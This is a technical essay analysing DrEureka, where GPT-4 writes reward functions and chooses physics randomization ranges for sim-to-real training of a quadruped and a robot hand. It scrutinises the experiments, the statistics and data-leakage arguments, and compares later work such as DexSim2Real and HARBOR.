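The summary is needed because a single score does not show which part of a reward function caused a problem. Each program returns its components separately, and the summary lists their values at intervals during training. For the yoga ball, for example, GPT-4's first program rewarded the robot for staying above a certain height, keeping its feet near the top of the ball and moving smoothly. After reading the summary, GPT-4 doubled the weight of the height component, multiplied the weight of smoothness by five, and replaced the all-or-nothing height reward with an exponential formula meant to make learning easier. The task score, which roughly counts the time steps the robot stays on the ball, rose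 from an average of 116 over the training run to 408.

The exponential formula probably contributed little to the improvement. It divides the robot's height above the threshold by 10 before taking the exponential, and a robot on a yoga ball is only a few tens of centimetres above the threshold. Apart from the doubled weight, the new formula therefore stays within a few per cent of the old one. Whatever reason GPT-4 gave, the improvement probably came from the changed weights or from chance.

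Eureka has a weakness that matters once a policy leaves the simulator. A simulated robot can often score higher by overdriving its motors or moving in an unnatural way, so the search tends to favour reward functions that permit this. DrEureka therefore adds a safety instruction to the task description. For the running task, the instruction explains that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with small changes from one command to the next. It also asks for a torso height near 0.34 metres, a level body, and smooth leg movements that avoid the limits of the joints. GPT-4's final reward function for this task was

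$$R = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|z-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5\lVert g-g_0\rVert} \cdot L \cdot e^{-0.1\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed and $z$ the height of the torso. The vector $g$ is the direction of gravity relative to the robot's body, and $g_0$ is its value when the body is level. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise, and $a_t$ and $a_{t-1}$ are the current and previous motor commands. Because the factors multiply and none exceeds 1, speed cannot make up for bad posture. A robot that runs at exactly 2 metres per second with its torso 20 cm too low receives $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the full reward. The human-written reward function that Ma and colleagues used for comparison adds twelve weighted terms instead.

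Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 write the safety terms together with the rest of the reward function instead of adding them to a finished one. A safety term with too much weight can make the robot excessively cautious, and they expected GPT-4 to balance the terms better if it wrote them together. Still, the four factors other than speed correspond closely to phrases in the safety instruction, so GPT-4 was turning people's description of safe running into a formula.

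### Testing the policy one parameter at a time

GPT-4 could now propose randomization ranges directly, but it would have little information about their scale. In this simulator, 5 is a reasonable value for added mass, while reasonable values for joint friction are below 0.01. The parameters' names and default values do not indicate these scales, and neither do the simulator's limits, many of which are infinite.

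The second stage measures the scale by testing the initial policy. The result is the *reward-aware physics prior*, or RAPP, which consists of one range per parameter. It is "reward-aware" because the ranges depend on the policy that the reward function produced. A policy that has learned a cautious gait, for example, may cope with different frictions than one that has learned to sprint. The procedure is as follows:

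1. Choose a parameter and start with an empty range for it.
2. Set the parameter to the first value on a list of search values, and leave all other parameters at their defaults.
3. Run the initial policy in this simulation.
4. If the policy meets the success criterion, extend the range just far enough to include the value. If it fails, leave the range alone.
5. Do the same for the remaining values on the list, then output the lowest and highest successful value.
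6. Move on to the next parameter.

In symbols, if $\mathcal{R}_i$ is the list of search values for parameter $x_i$, the limits are

$$l_i = \min\{r \in \mathcal{R}_i : \text{success at } x_i = r\}, \qquad h_i = \max\{r \in \mathcal{R}_i : \text{success at } x_i = r\}$$

This search takes little compute because it requires no training. With ten search values for each of 13 parameters, it would take 130 rollouts, which can run in parallel.

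The search values do not have to be well chosen. For the running robot, Ma and colleagues used four general-purpose ranges: 0 to 10, 0 to 1, −10 to 10, and 0 to 2. The search even moved the centre of mass by up to 10 metres on a robot less than a metre long. The policy failed at such values, so RAPP reduced the range to 10 cm either way.

One weakness of RAPP is that it keeps only the lowest and highest successful values, so it loses any failures between them. Suppose the robot runs well with a joint stiffness of 0.1 or 1, but at 0.5 its legs vibrate and it falls. RAPP would output a range from 0.1 to 1, with no sign of the failure at 0.5. This may do little harm in training, where a new policy can learn to deal with the vibration, but for someone looking for failures, the one at 0.5 would be the most useful result of the test.

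RAPP also never changes two parameters together. In the running task, the initial policy passed separately with motors at half strength and with 5 kg of added mass. Whether it could carry the 5 kg with half-strength motors is unknown. Testing every combination is impractical because ten values for each of 13 parameters would require ten trillion simulations.

A simple made-up model shows how much this can matter. Each parameter's distance from its default is expressed as a fraction of the distance to its RAPP limit, and the policy succeeds whenever the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1. Any one parameter can then reach its limit, but only if all the others stay at their defaults. With two parameters, the policy succeeds in 79% of random draws from the RAPP ranges, but with 13 it succeeds in only about one draw out of 9,000.

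The example shows why a range that is safe for each parameter separately can be far too wide when all the parameters vary at once. Real robots will not follow this formula, however, and the final policy, which trains on varied simulations, may learn to handle combinations on which the initial policy fails, and perhaps single values outside the RAPP range.

### From tested ranges to training ranges

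Automatic domain randomization also looks for values that a policy can handle, but it trains directly on the ranges it finds. DrEureka instead gives its RAPP ranges to GPT-4 as guidance. The prompt contains a description of the task, the parameters with their ranges, and instructions to decide which parameters are worth varying and how far, with a reason for each. DrEureka also tells GPT-4 that the new ranges need not cover most of the old ones and that more randomization makes the task harder to learn with a fixed amount of computation.

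The table shows the 13 parameters of the running task at both steps. The last column gives the width of GPT-4's range as a share of the RAPP range's width.

| Parameter | Values searched | RAPP range | GPT-4's range | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0.5 to 5 | 45% |
| Restitution (bounciness) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% |
| Added mass | −10 to 10 | −5 to 5 | −2 to 2 | 40% |
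| Shift of the centre of mass | −10 to 10 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.05 | 50% |
| Motor strength, as a multiple | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.75 | 67% |
| Controller's response to position error, as a multiple | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 50% |
| Controller's damping, as a multiple | 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 50% |
| Joint stiffness | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 60% |
| Joint damping | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 60% |
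| Joint friction | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 | 50% |
| Added joint inertia | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.005 | 50% |
| Speed of random pushes | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% |
| Gravity offset | −10 to 10 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 20% |

GPT-4 wrote its reasons as comments in the code:

- **Friction, 0.5 to 5:** a moderate range should cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt.
- **Restitution, 0 to 0.5:** a running robot does not need to bounce, so the lower half is enough to cover minor impacts.
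- **Gravity offset, −0.2 to 0.2:** small changes can stand for gentle slopes and similar variations.

The typical range shrank by about half, which sounds like a mild adjustment. But the ranges together define a 13-dimensional box of possible environments, and the volume of a box is the product of its sides. Multiplying the shares in the last column gives

$$0.45 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \times \dots \times 0.2 \approx 0.0000675$$

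or about one part in 15,000. Ma and colleagues do not give this figure. The calculation counts gravity as a single interval, although the simulator adds an offset along each of the three axes, so the true share is smaller still.

A policy trained on the full RAPP ranges would therefore almost never encounter an environment that falls within all of GPT-4's ranges. On average, between six and seven of the 13 parameters in each draw fall outside GPT-4's limits. In the made-up model above, halving every range around its default raises the share of draws that the policy can handle from one in 9,000 to nearly 40%. So some of the benefit may come just from narrowing the ranges, whether or not GPT-4's reasons are good.

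RAPP narrowed the ranges far more than GPT-4 did. The same multiplication, applied to the step from the searched values to the RAPP ranges, leaves about one part in ten trillion of the searched volume. That figure depends on how wide people made the search, and much of the volume was nonsense, such as the displaced centre of mass. But GPT-4 seems to have needed the RAPP ranges, because when Ma and colleagues left them out of the prompt, nearly all the resulting policies behaved dangerously on the robot.

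The table shows one of 16 sets of ranges. Ma and colleagues send GPT-4 the same prompt 16 times, and the sets differ because the model's output is partly random. The ranges then stay fixed while each policy trains. Ma and colleagues do not send the policies' results back to GPT-4, so the ranges are not repeatedly improved as the reward function is. On their project page, *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* (2024), they suggest using failures on the real robot as feedback for further rounds.

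The 16 policies are hard to rank in simulation because each one trained on its own distribution. A policy trained on narrow ranges may score well only because its environments are easy. Ma and colleagues therefore ran all 16 on the robot, and they name the lack of a better selection method as a limitation.

### Do the reasons explain the numbers?

GPT-4's reasons are sensible in general, but some fit the numbers poorly. Tiles, grass and dirt seldom have a friction coefficient much above 1. If the simulator's friction parameter works like an ordinary coefficient, almost 90% of the draws between 0.5 and 5 are above 1. The range also leaves out values below 0.5, where wet tiles would probably fall.

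The gravity range is also hard to reconcile with the reason given for it. A sideways offset of 0.2 affects the robot like a slope of about 1.2 degrees, while the RAPP limit of 1 is equivalent to a slope of nearly 6 degrees. The prompt describes a robot that will run on varied indoor and outdoor terrain, where slopes of several degrees are common. The policies still ran well on the real robot, so the ranges evidently did not need to be realistic to be useful.

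The order of the text is another reason for caution. In the running example, the language model writes a general remark about the parameter, then the range, then a comment justifying the range. Because the model writes from beginning to end, that comment cannot have influenced the range, though both may draw on the same knowledge. Five of the 13 ranges are the RAPP limits divided by two, which a program with no knowledge of physics could have produced.

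The cube task offers better evidence that meaning influenced the ranges. The RAPP range for the cube's mass was 0.01 to 1 kg, but the prompt gave the real cube's mass as 0.046 kg. GPT-4 chose 0.04 to 0.05 kg, about 1% of the RAPP range, and explained that the measurement allowed only slight variation. For the cube's friction, which nobody had measured, it kept 70% of the range because surface materials vary a lot. This contrast fits the advice of Rizvi and Tomar. A numerical search given only the two RAPP ranges would have had no basis for treating mass and friction so differently.

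The yoga ball, like the wet counter, required translating a real-world property into parameters the simulator had. The simulator had no parameter for deformation. The prompt described the simulated ball as solid and rigid, and the real one as hollow, bouncy and easily deformed. GPT-4 therefore chose a restitution range of 0.4 to 0.9 for the ball, within the RAPP range of 0 to 1, to prepare the robot for a bouncy ball. It also kept the full range of friction between robot and ball, from 0.1 to 1, on the grounds that the real ball would be less predictable.

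### What people still supplied

Ma and colleagues describe DrEureka as working without human intervention. That is a fair description of the steps between the prompt and the finished policies, which an engineer would otherwise spend adjusting rewards and ranges by trial and error. But people had already supplied a good deal:

- **The parameter list.** It had 13 entries for running, 10 for the cube and 16 for the yoga ball. For the running task, Ma and colleagues took candidates from the simulator's documentation and dropped those that had no effect.
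- **The search values and the success criterion for RAPP.** In the released code, both are in a file that people write by hand, according to a copy of the instructions in Trendshift's *AI prompts*.
- **The safety instruction.** Besides general advice, it contained specific numbers, such as the torso height of 0.34 metres, a target speed for the cube of 0.25 radians per second, and a suitable weight for a penalty on motor torque.
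- **Facts about the real objects.** These were the measured mass of the cube and the warning that the real ball deforms.

The search values mattered more for the cube than for the running robot. In the cube task, all ten RAPP ranges are identical to the ranges that Ma and colleagues searched, so RAPP did not narrow any of them. Taken at face value, this means the initial policy could turn a 1 kg cube, about 22 times the weight of the real one. The success criterion may also have been easy to meet. Either way, Ma and colleagues chose the sensible scale of the numbers when they set the search values. For example, they searched joint friction only up to 0.1 for the cube, compared with 10 for the running robot.

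In the three sets of ranges that Ma and colleagues print in full, GPT-4 kept every parameter on the list, although the prompt allowed it to leave some out. It could not add parameters, and because it gave only a lower and an upper limit for each one, it could not make two vary together. Its comment on friction mentions grass, but the simulation contained no grass, only a friction value that the computer drew independently of how bouncy the ground was. GPT-4 chose numbers for reasons related to the task, but it did not invent new scenes. To train the robot on stairs or loose gravel, a person would have had to build these into the simulator before GPT-4 could set a range for them.

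## What did DrEureka's experiments show about the language model's contribution?

DrEureka's policies ran faster on a real robot than a policy from a setup designed by human researchers. The two setups also had different reward functions and lists of parameters, so this result alone does not show how much GPT-4's choice of ranges contributed. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated the running experiment with other ranges and the same reward function. These repeats are the best evidence of what the language model added, though many are based on very few runs.

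### Running on a real track

Ma and colleagues measured the Go1's speed and the distance it covered on a 5-metre track in their lab. They set a target speed of 2 metres per second as a compromise between difficulty and safety. For comparison, they used the reward function and ranges from an earlier project on fast four-legged running. They trained each configuration three times, each with a different random seed, the starting point for the random numbers used in training. The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations.

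| Training setup | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed reward function and ranges | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |
| Eureka (no safety instruction, no randomization) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 policies | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 policies | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |

The best of DrEureka's 16 policies was 39% faster than the human-designed one and went 20% further, while the average was 26% faster and went 11% further. The average is the fairer figure, because Ma and colleagues had to run all 16 on the robot to identify the best. An engineer who trained one policy with one of GPT-4's sets of ranges should expect a speed of about 1.66 metres per second.

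Picking the highest of 16 noisy measurements also tends to exaggerate how good the best policy is. The exaggeration is probably small here, because that policy matched or beat the human-designed one in all three of Ma and colleagues' further tests: on artificial grass, on outdoor pavement, and with socks on the robot's feet.

The human-designed policy had a disadvantage in this comparison because it had learned to run at many speeds on command, but Ma and colleagues tested it only at the speed GPT-4's reward function was written for. The researchers say the ranking matters less than whether DrEureka can produce a policy that works on the robot at all.

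### The effect of the safety instruction

The largest improvement came from adding a safety instruction, before any randomization. In simulation, plain Eureka's policy was faster, at 1.83 metres per second compared with 1.70 for the policy trained with the instruction. But Eureka's policy ran with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. With the instruction but no randomization, the real robot reached 1.21 metres per second. People wrote the instruction, so this gain can't be credited entirely to GPT-4.

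With human-designed randomization ranges, the real robot reached similar speeds using GPT-4's reward function and the human-written one, at 1.35 and 1.32 metres per second respectively. But GPT-4's function was easier to train with. The human-written function depends on a *curriculum*, which raises the target speed gradually during training. When Ma and colleagues fixed the target at 2 metres per second from the start, a policy trained with the human-written function made little progress in simulation, while one trained with GPT-4's function learned well.

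### Changing only the ranges

All the policies in the next table trained with GPT-4's reward function, so the differences between them should come from the ranges.

| Randomization ranges | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 policies | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| Cross-entropy search within the RAPP ranges | 1.46 ± 0.12 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
| Full RAPP ranges | 1.43 ± 0.45 | 4.33 ± 0.58 |
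| Human-designed ranges | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| BayRn within the RAPP ranges | 1.28 ± 0.62 | 4.00 ± 1.73 |
| No randomization | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| Random ranges within the RAPP ranges | 0.98 ± 0.45 | 2.81 ± 1.80 |
| GPT-4 without the RAPP ranges | 0.09 ± 0.36 | 0.31 ± 1.25 |
| GPT-4 with the searched values instead | 0.08 ± 0.33 | 0.28 ± 1.13 |
| Cross-entropy search from the simulator's defaults | 0.00 | 0.00 |

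The comparison with the full RAPP ranges is the most direct evidence about GPT-4's judgement, because a program can find those ranges without a language model. GPT-4's narrower ranges gave an average speed 0.23 metres per second (16%) higher than the full ranges did.

The spreads are large compared with this difference. The range within one standard deviation of GPT-4's average is 1.41 to 1.91. The same range is 0.98 to 1.88 for the full RAPP ranges, 1.34 to 1.58 for the cross-entropy search, 1.19 to 1.51 for the human-designed ranges, 0.66 to 1.90 for BayRn, 0.82 to 1.60 without randomization and 0.53 to 1.43 for random ranges. All of these overlap with GPT-4's, though random ranges do so by only 0.02.

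Overlap does not prove that there is no difference, because a standard deviation describes the scatter of single runs and an average over many runs is more precise. But several of these averages seem to come from only three runs. For example, BayRn's distance of 4.00 ± 1.73 metres is exactly what runs of 5, 5 and 2 metres would give, and the 4.83 ± 0.29 for the human-designed ranges fits runs of 5, 5 and 4.5 metres. If the full RAPP ranges also had three runs, the standard error of their average speed is

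$$\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.26$$

metres per second, which is more than the 0.23 that separates them from GPT-4's ranges. GPT-4's lead over the full RAPP ranges may therefore be due to chance. Its lead over the cross-entropy search is slightly smaller, at 0.20, but more likely to be real because the search's results varied less.

GPT-4's spread of 0.25 probably understates how much DrEureka's results would vary if someone reran the whole procedure, because all 16 policies share one reward function and one set of RAPP ranges.

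Ma and colleagues also measured the torque at the robot's hips, which is better evidence that the narrower ranges made a difference. On the real robot, policies trained on GPT-4's ranges used less torque than policies trained on the full RAPP ranges. Ma and colleagues think the wide ranges, especially for friction, made the robot use more force than it needed. That explanation is plausible, but it would apply to any sensible way of narrowing the ranges, including one without a language model.

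The random ranges do not rule this out, even though they were also narrower than the RAPP ranges and did much worse than GPT-4's, because they are a poor control. Presumably a program drew both limits of each range at random. Each range would then contain the real robot's value at most half the time, so on average the ranges would miss the value for at least six of the 13 parameters. A policy trained on them would learn mostly from simulated robots unlike the real one. A better control would shrink every RAPP range by half towards the simulator's default values, so that the defaults stay inside the ranges. Ma and colleagues did not test this, so it remains unclear how much GPT-4's reasoning about individual parameters helped.

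GPT-4's lead of 0.31 metres per second over the human-designed ranges could come partly from four extra parameters that people had chosen. Ma and colleagues added joint stiffness, damping, friction and inertia to the list of parameters, and the earlier project had varied none of these four.

### What happened without the measured ranges

To test whether GPT-4 needed RAPP, Ma and colleagues removed the ranges from the prompt, leaving only the parameter names and a few short explanations. Of the 16 policies trained on the resulting ranges, 15 were jerky and dangerous on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors. They recorded zero speed and zero distance for all 15. They then gave GPT-4 the very wide ranges that RAPP had searched, and again 15 of 16 policies failed. GPT-4 evidently needed numbers of the right size, and it did not correct for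 numbers that were far too large.

Without any ranges in the prompt, the averages in the table fit one policy that ran the full 5 metres at about 1.44 metres per second and 15 that scored zero. With the searched values, the one policy that worked ran about 4.5 metres at about 1.3 metres per second. So GPT-4 could produce usable ranges without RAPP, but only about once in 16 attempts. With RAPP, all 16 policies apparently worked, because a single zero would have made the spread much larger than 0.25.

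One badly scaled range can spoil the training. For example, a joint friction range of 0 to 0.5 has an upper limit 50 times the highest value at which the initial policy had succeeded, though it looks modest to a reader who does not know the simulator. A few hundred short simulations can reveal the right scale, which is not clear from knowing only that friction matters for running.

Like the language model, the cross-entropy search failed without RAPP's simulated tests. When it started from the simulator's default values with a variance of 1 for every parameter, as Vuong and colleagues had done, it produced policies that could not run. When it started within the RAPP ranges, it reached 1.46 metres per second. With RAPP in place, the choice between a language model and a numerical search changed the speed by only about 0.2 metres per second.

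### The comparison with numerical search

Ma and colleagues allowed every method 16 sets of ranges. The cross-entropy search tried four sets in each of four rounds. BayRn started with eight random sets and then chose eight more, one at a time. Both searches had to wait for real trials before continuing, so the cross-entropy search took about 10 hours and BayRn about 20. DrEureka took 3 hours because it trains all its policies in parallel.

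Ma and colleagues argue that the comparison favours the numerical methods, because these learn from real trials and GPT-4 gets no such feedback. This is true of DrEureka's average, which needs no real trials to choose between policies, but not of its best policy, which was found by testing all 16 in real trials.

Having so few trials probably hurt the numerical methods most. They had to tune 26 numbers, a lower and an upper limit for each of 13 parameters, using only 16 noisy measurements. GPT-4 could use what it had already learned about robots, which is an advantage when each trial takes an engineer's time and may damage the hardware. The experiment does not show which method would do best with 100 or 1,000 trials. It also does not compare the best of GPT-4's 16 policies with the best of 16 policies trained on random ranges. Ma and colleagues report only an average for the random ranges,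 though they mention that several of the random starting points for the two searches worked reasonably well.

### Could GPT-4 have remembered the answers?

The human-designed ranges were part of a public code base, so GPT-4 may have seen them during its own training, a problem known as *data leakage*. If so, DrEureka's success would be partly due to memorization. Ma and colleagues argue that leakage did not occur, because a model that remembered the ranges should have been able to produce sensible ones without RAPP, and GPT-4 mostly failed to.

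This argument is weaker than they suggest. The prompt asked for 13 ranges, but the human researchers had used only nine of those parameters. GPT-4 could have recalled all nine ranges perfectly and still guessed the wrong scale for joint friction, and that error alone might have made the robot dangerous. Language models also sometimes reproduce training data only when given a cue, and the RAPP ranges could have been that cue. A more direct test would have been to ask GPT-4 for ranges for only the nine shared parameters and compare them with the human-designed ones.

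There are better reasons to doubt that leakage explains the result. The human-designed ranges gave a speed of 1.35 metres per second with GPT-4's reward function, so copying them would not have produced an average of 1.66. GPT-4's reward function also looks quite different from the human-written one, since it multiplies five factors instead of adding twelve terms. For the yoga ball, there was no existing reward function or set of ranges to copy.

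### Turning a cube

The second test used the LEAP hand, a low-cost robot hand with 16 joints. It had 20 seconds to turn a cube in its palm as far as possible. The policy received only the joint angles and a memory of earlier ones, so it had no direct information about where the cube was.

| Policy | Rotation (radians) | Time before the cube fell (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |
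| DrEureka, average | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 16.29 ± 6.28 |
| DrEureka, best | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 20.00 ± 0.00 |

The best policy rotated the cube about one and a half turns in 20 seconds, and the human-designed policy rotated it about half a turn. The best policy therefore turned it 2.9 times as far, or 190% further. Ma and colleagues write "nearly 300% more" in their introduction, which would mean almost four times as far, but they give the correct figure of nearly three times in their results section.

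The average policy was again less impressive, turning the cube 44% further than the human-designed policy. Some of the DrEureka policies also dropped the cube, while the human-designed one never did. Ma and colleagues explain that the task leaves little room for error, so policies tend to do either very well or very badly. Testing all 16 policies in the real world therefore matters more here than in the running task, because an engineer who trained only one policy might easily get a bad one.

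Ma and colleagues did not repeat the cube experiment with the same reward function and different ranges. The improvement might therefore come from GPT-4's reward function, its ranges, the cube's measured mass given in the prompt, or the five parameters that Ma and colleagues had added to the human researchers' list.

### Balancing on a yoga ball

Ma and colleagues chose the yoga ball to see whether DrEureka could help with a task that nobody had yet set up for this robot. The ball was 34 inches (86 cm) across. In the lab, a person used a leash to keep the robot within a metre of a central point. The person held the leash parallel to the ground so that it would not support the robot.

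The robot stayed on the real ball for 15.4 ± 4.17 seconds on average, compared with 10.7 ± 5.20 seconds in simulation. Simulated robots don't usually do worse than real ones. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the wide range of conditions and disturbances in the simulation, which made it harder than the lab.

Ma and colleagues also took the robot outdoors, where it walked on the ball for more than four minutes over grass, pavements and wooden bridges. It kept its balance when someone kicked the ball and while the ball was losing air. Additional controls limited the robot's speed in these trials. The outdoor runs are demonstrations, and Ma and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made or how often the robot fell. *Language Model Guided Sim-To-Real Transfer* includes an uncut five-minute video and shows several falls.

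This was a hard task, and the policy's success on a soft ball is remarkable because the simulated ball was rigid. But the experiment did not compare this policy with ones trained on the full RAPP ranges, random ranges, or ranges chosen by an engineer. The simulator also included a model of the robot's motors that an earlier project had trained on recordings from real hardware, which may have helped considerably with the transfer. The yoga ball experiment therefore shows that DrEureka can work on a new task, but it doesn't measure how much GPT-4's ranges contributed.

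### Limits and later models

Besides the fixed ranges and the difficulty of choosing among the 16 policies, Ma and colleagues list the policies' lack of camera input as a limitation. All the ranges concern physics rather than what a camera would see, so the experiments did not test whether GPT-4 would make good choices about lighting, textures or clutter.

The results are also getting old, since Ma and colleagues published them in July 2024. A newer model than GPT-4 might know more about the simulator's parameters, or it could read the documentation and run its own tests before choosing the ranges. RAPP might then be unnecessary, or the model might do something similar without being told to.

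No one appears to have published a rerun of the range-setting stage with a model from 2025 or 2026. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists DrEureka among representative work on writing rewards and objectives for robot training. *DexSim2Real* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge how realistic the simulator's images look, and describes this method as complementary to DrEureka.

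The closest thing to a rerun concerns reward functions. In *HARBOR*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which language-model agents do most of the work of training a robot in simulation. For comparison, they ran Eureka with a newer language model, from Anthropic's Opus series. Eureka's policies succeeded in 99.7% of simulated attempts at lifting a box and 93.5% of attempts at grasping an object with a robot hand, but they never succeeded at stacking cubes or putting an object into a drawer. HARBOR's policies, with the same language model, succeeded about 90% of the time on both of those tasks.

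Li, Jin and their co-workers give two reasons for the gap. Eureka received too little information about what the robot was doing to detect that the object was hitting the drawer. It also lacked the rules of thumb that people had given HARBOR for multi-step tasks. A stronger model evidently does not make up for every weakness in the procedure around it, though this is not definite evidence about randomization ranges.

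HARBOR depends more on people for its ranges than DrEureka does. It fits the simulator's physics to recordings of the real robot that the user has to provide, and adjusts the ranges with human feedback. Even so, it had trouble finding physics parameters that gave stable control in one of its four simulators, MJLab, where its policies stacked cubes in only 22% of attempts and never succeeded at the grasping task. Finding workable physical values can apparently still be difficult for a newer model that can run many simulations, although the simulator may be part of the problem.

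### No search for failures

All of DrEureka's experiments concern training. Ma and colleagues measured how well policies ran, turned a cube or balanced after training on different randomization ranges. They did not search for the conditions under which a finished policy fails.

The RAPP tests come closest, but they are meant to find the limits of success, and they discard most of the information about failures. The final policies, which an engineer would put on a robot, never went through these tests. The outdoor trials and the trials with socks tested a final policy in unfamiliar conditions, but people chose those conditions, and there were only a few.

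GPT-4's instructions also encouraged it to leave out extreme values, which suits training but would be wrong for testing. A tester would want to know how the robot handles a slippery floor, particularly if it is also carrying a load and its motors are weak. Ma and colleagues never asked GPT-4 which such combinations might make the robot fall, so their results cannot show whether it would have guessed correctly.

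## What else have language and vision models been asked to vary in training?

In DrEureka, GPT-4 chose limits for a list of physics parameters. Researchers have since used language and vision models to vary how a scene looks, which objects are in it and the shape of the ground. Some of these models make their choices once, before training starts, while others revise them after receiving scores or training results.

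### Scoring images for realism

*DexSim2Real*, from May 2026, also tunes the distribution of simulation parameters, but it uses images where DrEureka used text. Its developers trained a robot arm with a four-fingered hand on six tasks, including stacking blocks, inserting a peg and pouring granular material. The parameters were friction, mass, three properties of the lighting, the amount of noise in the textures, and small errors in the camera's position and direction. The tuning works as follows:

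1. A program draws 20 sets of parameters from the current distribution and renders an image for each.
2. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, compares each image with photographs of the real robot. It rates the image's realism from 1 to 10, considering lighting, texture, geometry and physical plausibility.
3. A numerical optimiser changes the distribution in response to the scores, and the next round begins. The developers found that 10 to 15 rounds were enough.

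The optimiser is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). Much like the cross-entropy method that Vuong and colleagues used, it draws each batch of candidates from a bell curve centred near the previous best-scoring ones. It also adjusts the curve's width and direction, so if the best candidates tend to combine a bright lamp with a dull surface, the next batch will contain more such combinations. CMA-ES needs only the scores, which suits a critic that rates an image but doesn't indicate which number to change.

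With $\phi$ again standing for the numbers that define the distribution, the optimiser looks for

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \left( \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}\left[s(x)\right] + \lambda H(p_\phi) \right)$$

Here $s(x)$ is GPT-4V's score for an image rendered with parameters $x$, $H$ is the entropy of the distribution, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and $\lambda$ sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the best choice would be to use the single most realistic-looking setting every time, with no randomization.

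The developers set $\lambda$ to 0.3, which still strongly favours realism. If $p_\phi$ could take any shape, the best distribution would be proportional to $e^{s(x)/\lambda}$, a standard result. A setting that scores 8 would be $e^{1/0.3} \approx 28$ times as likely as one that scores 7. The real distribution is a mixture of bell curves and cannot follow the scores that closely. Its final entropy was only 18% below that of the initial uniform distribution, while the average score rose from 4.2 to 7.8.

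To measure what GPT-4V contributed, the developers changed only how the system chose its randomization. They tested each task in 50 real trials for each of three training runs, and the people judging success did not know which method they were watching.

| How the system chose the randomization | Mean real success |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V's scores | 78.2% |
| GPT-4V's scores, without the entropy term | 71.6% |
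| *Active Domain Randomization* | 69.3% |
| Random scores from 1 to 10 | 67.1% |
| Hand-tuned ranges | 65.8% |

The random scores are a good control, because they involved the same amount of optimisation without any information from the images. GPT-4V's scores raised the success rate by 11 percentage points over the random ones, so they evidently contained useful information. The 78.2% may be slightly inflated, since the developers tried four values of $\lambda$ and seem to have picked the best one by the same real-world success rate. However, even the worst of the four gave 72.3%.

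*DexSim2Real* also reports a 13-point lead over DrEureka, which succeeded in 65.1% of trials. This is weak evidence that images are better than text for choosing ranges, because the two systems differed in other ways. DexSim2Real's policy used touch sensors as well as cameras, and it was trained on subtasks of rising difficulty that a language model had planned. With these advantages and hand-tuned ranges, it reached 65.8%, as the table shows, so it matched DrEureka even without GPT-4V's scores. A plainer system with hand-tuned ranges reached only 45.2%. DrEureka therefore gained about 20 points over hand-tuned ranges in the plainer system, while the realism scores gained about 12 over hand-tuned ranges in DexSim2Real, though DrEureka's gain presumably includes the effect of its reward functions. The developers did not try DrEureka's ranges with their own policy, which would have been the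 direct comparison.

The tuning brought friction closer to its measured values and cut the mean error from 0.35 to 0.08, which is hard to explain. Friction affects how objects move, and a slippery mug standing still looks much like one that grips, so GPT-4V's scores should have contained little information about friction unless the images happened to show objects that had slid. The paper also lists optimiser settings of 16 candidates in each of 50 generations, which would require 800 evaluations, but it reports only 200 to 300 queries to GPT-4V per task.

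Vision-language models also make mistakes when they judge images of robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites FailBench, a benchmark of 2,197 real and simulated attempts at handling objects. The best of 13 such models recognised success with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Rating realism is a different task and may be easier. GPT-4V's ratings were at least fairly stable, since rewording the prompt changed DexSim2Real's success rate by less than 2%.

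A project can use a language model in training while people still choose the physics ranges. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), a language model writes the specification used to compute the reward, but the friction range, 0.6 to 1.4, comes from the existing training setup. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to guide the training of robot hands, but multiplies the joints' stiffness and damping by random factors from a fixed range of 0.3 to 3.

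### Describing appearance in words

GPT-4V could only make the existing simulated scene look more or less like a photograph. In *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the simulator's images with generated ones. They trained a Unitree Go1 to climb stairs, jump hurdles and follow a football or traffic cone, using a single colour camera.

The LucidSim system still uses a simulator for the physics. The simulator produces a depth image, which records how far away each point is, and masks that mark which pixels belong to the stairs or the ball. ChatGPT writes descriptions of places, and an image generator produces a picture that fits both the description and the geometry. If the generator follows the depth image too loosely, it may add a step where the simulation has none, but following it too strictly makes the picture less detailed.

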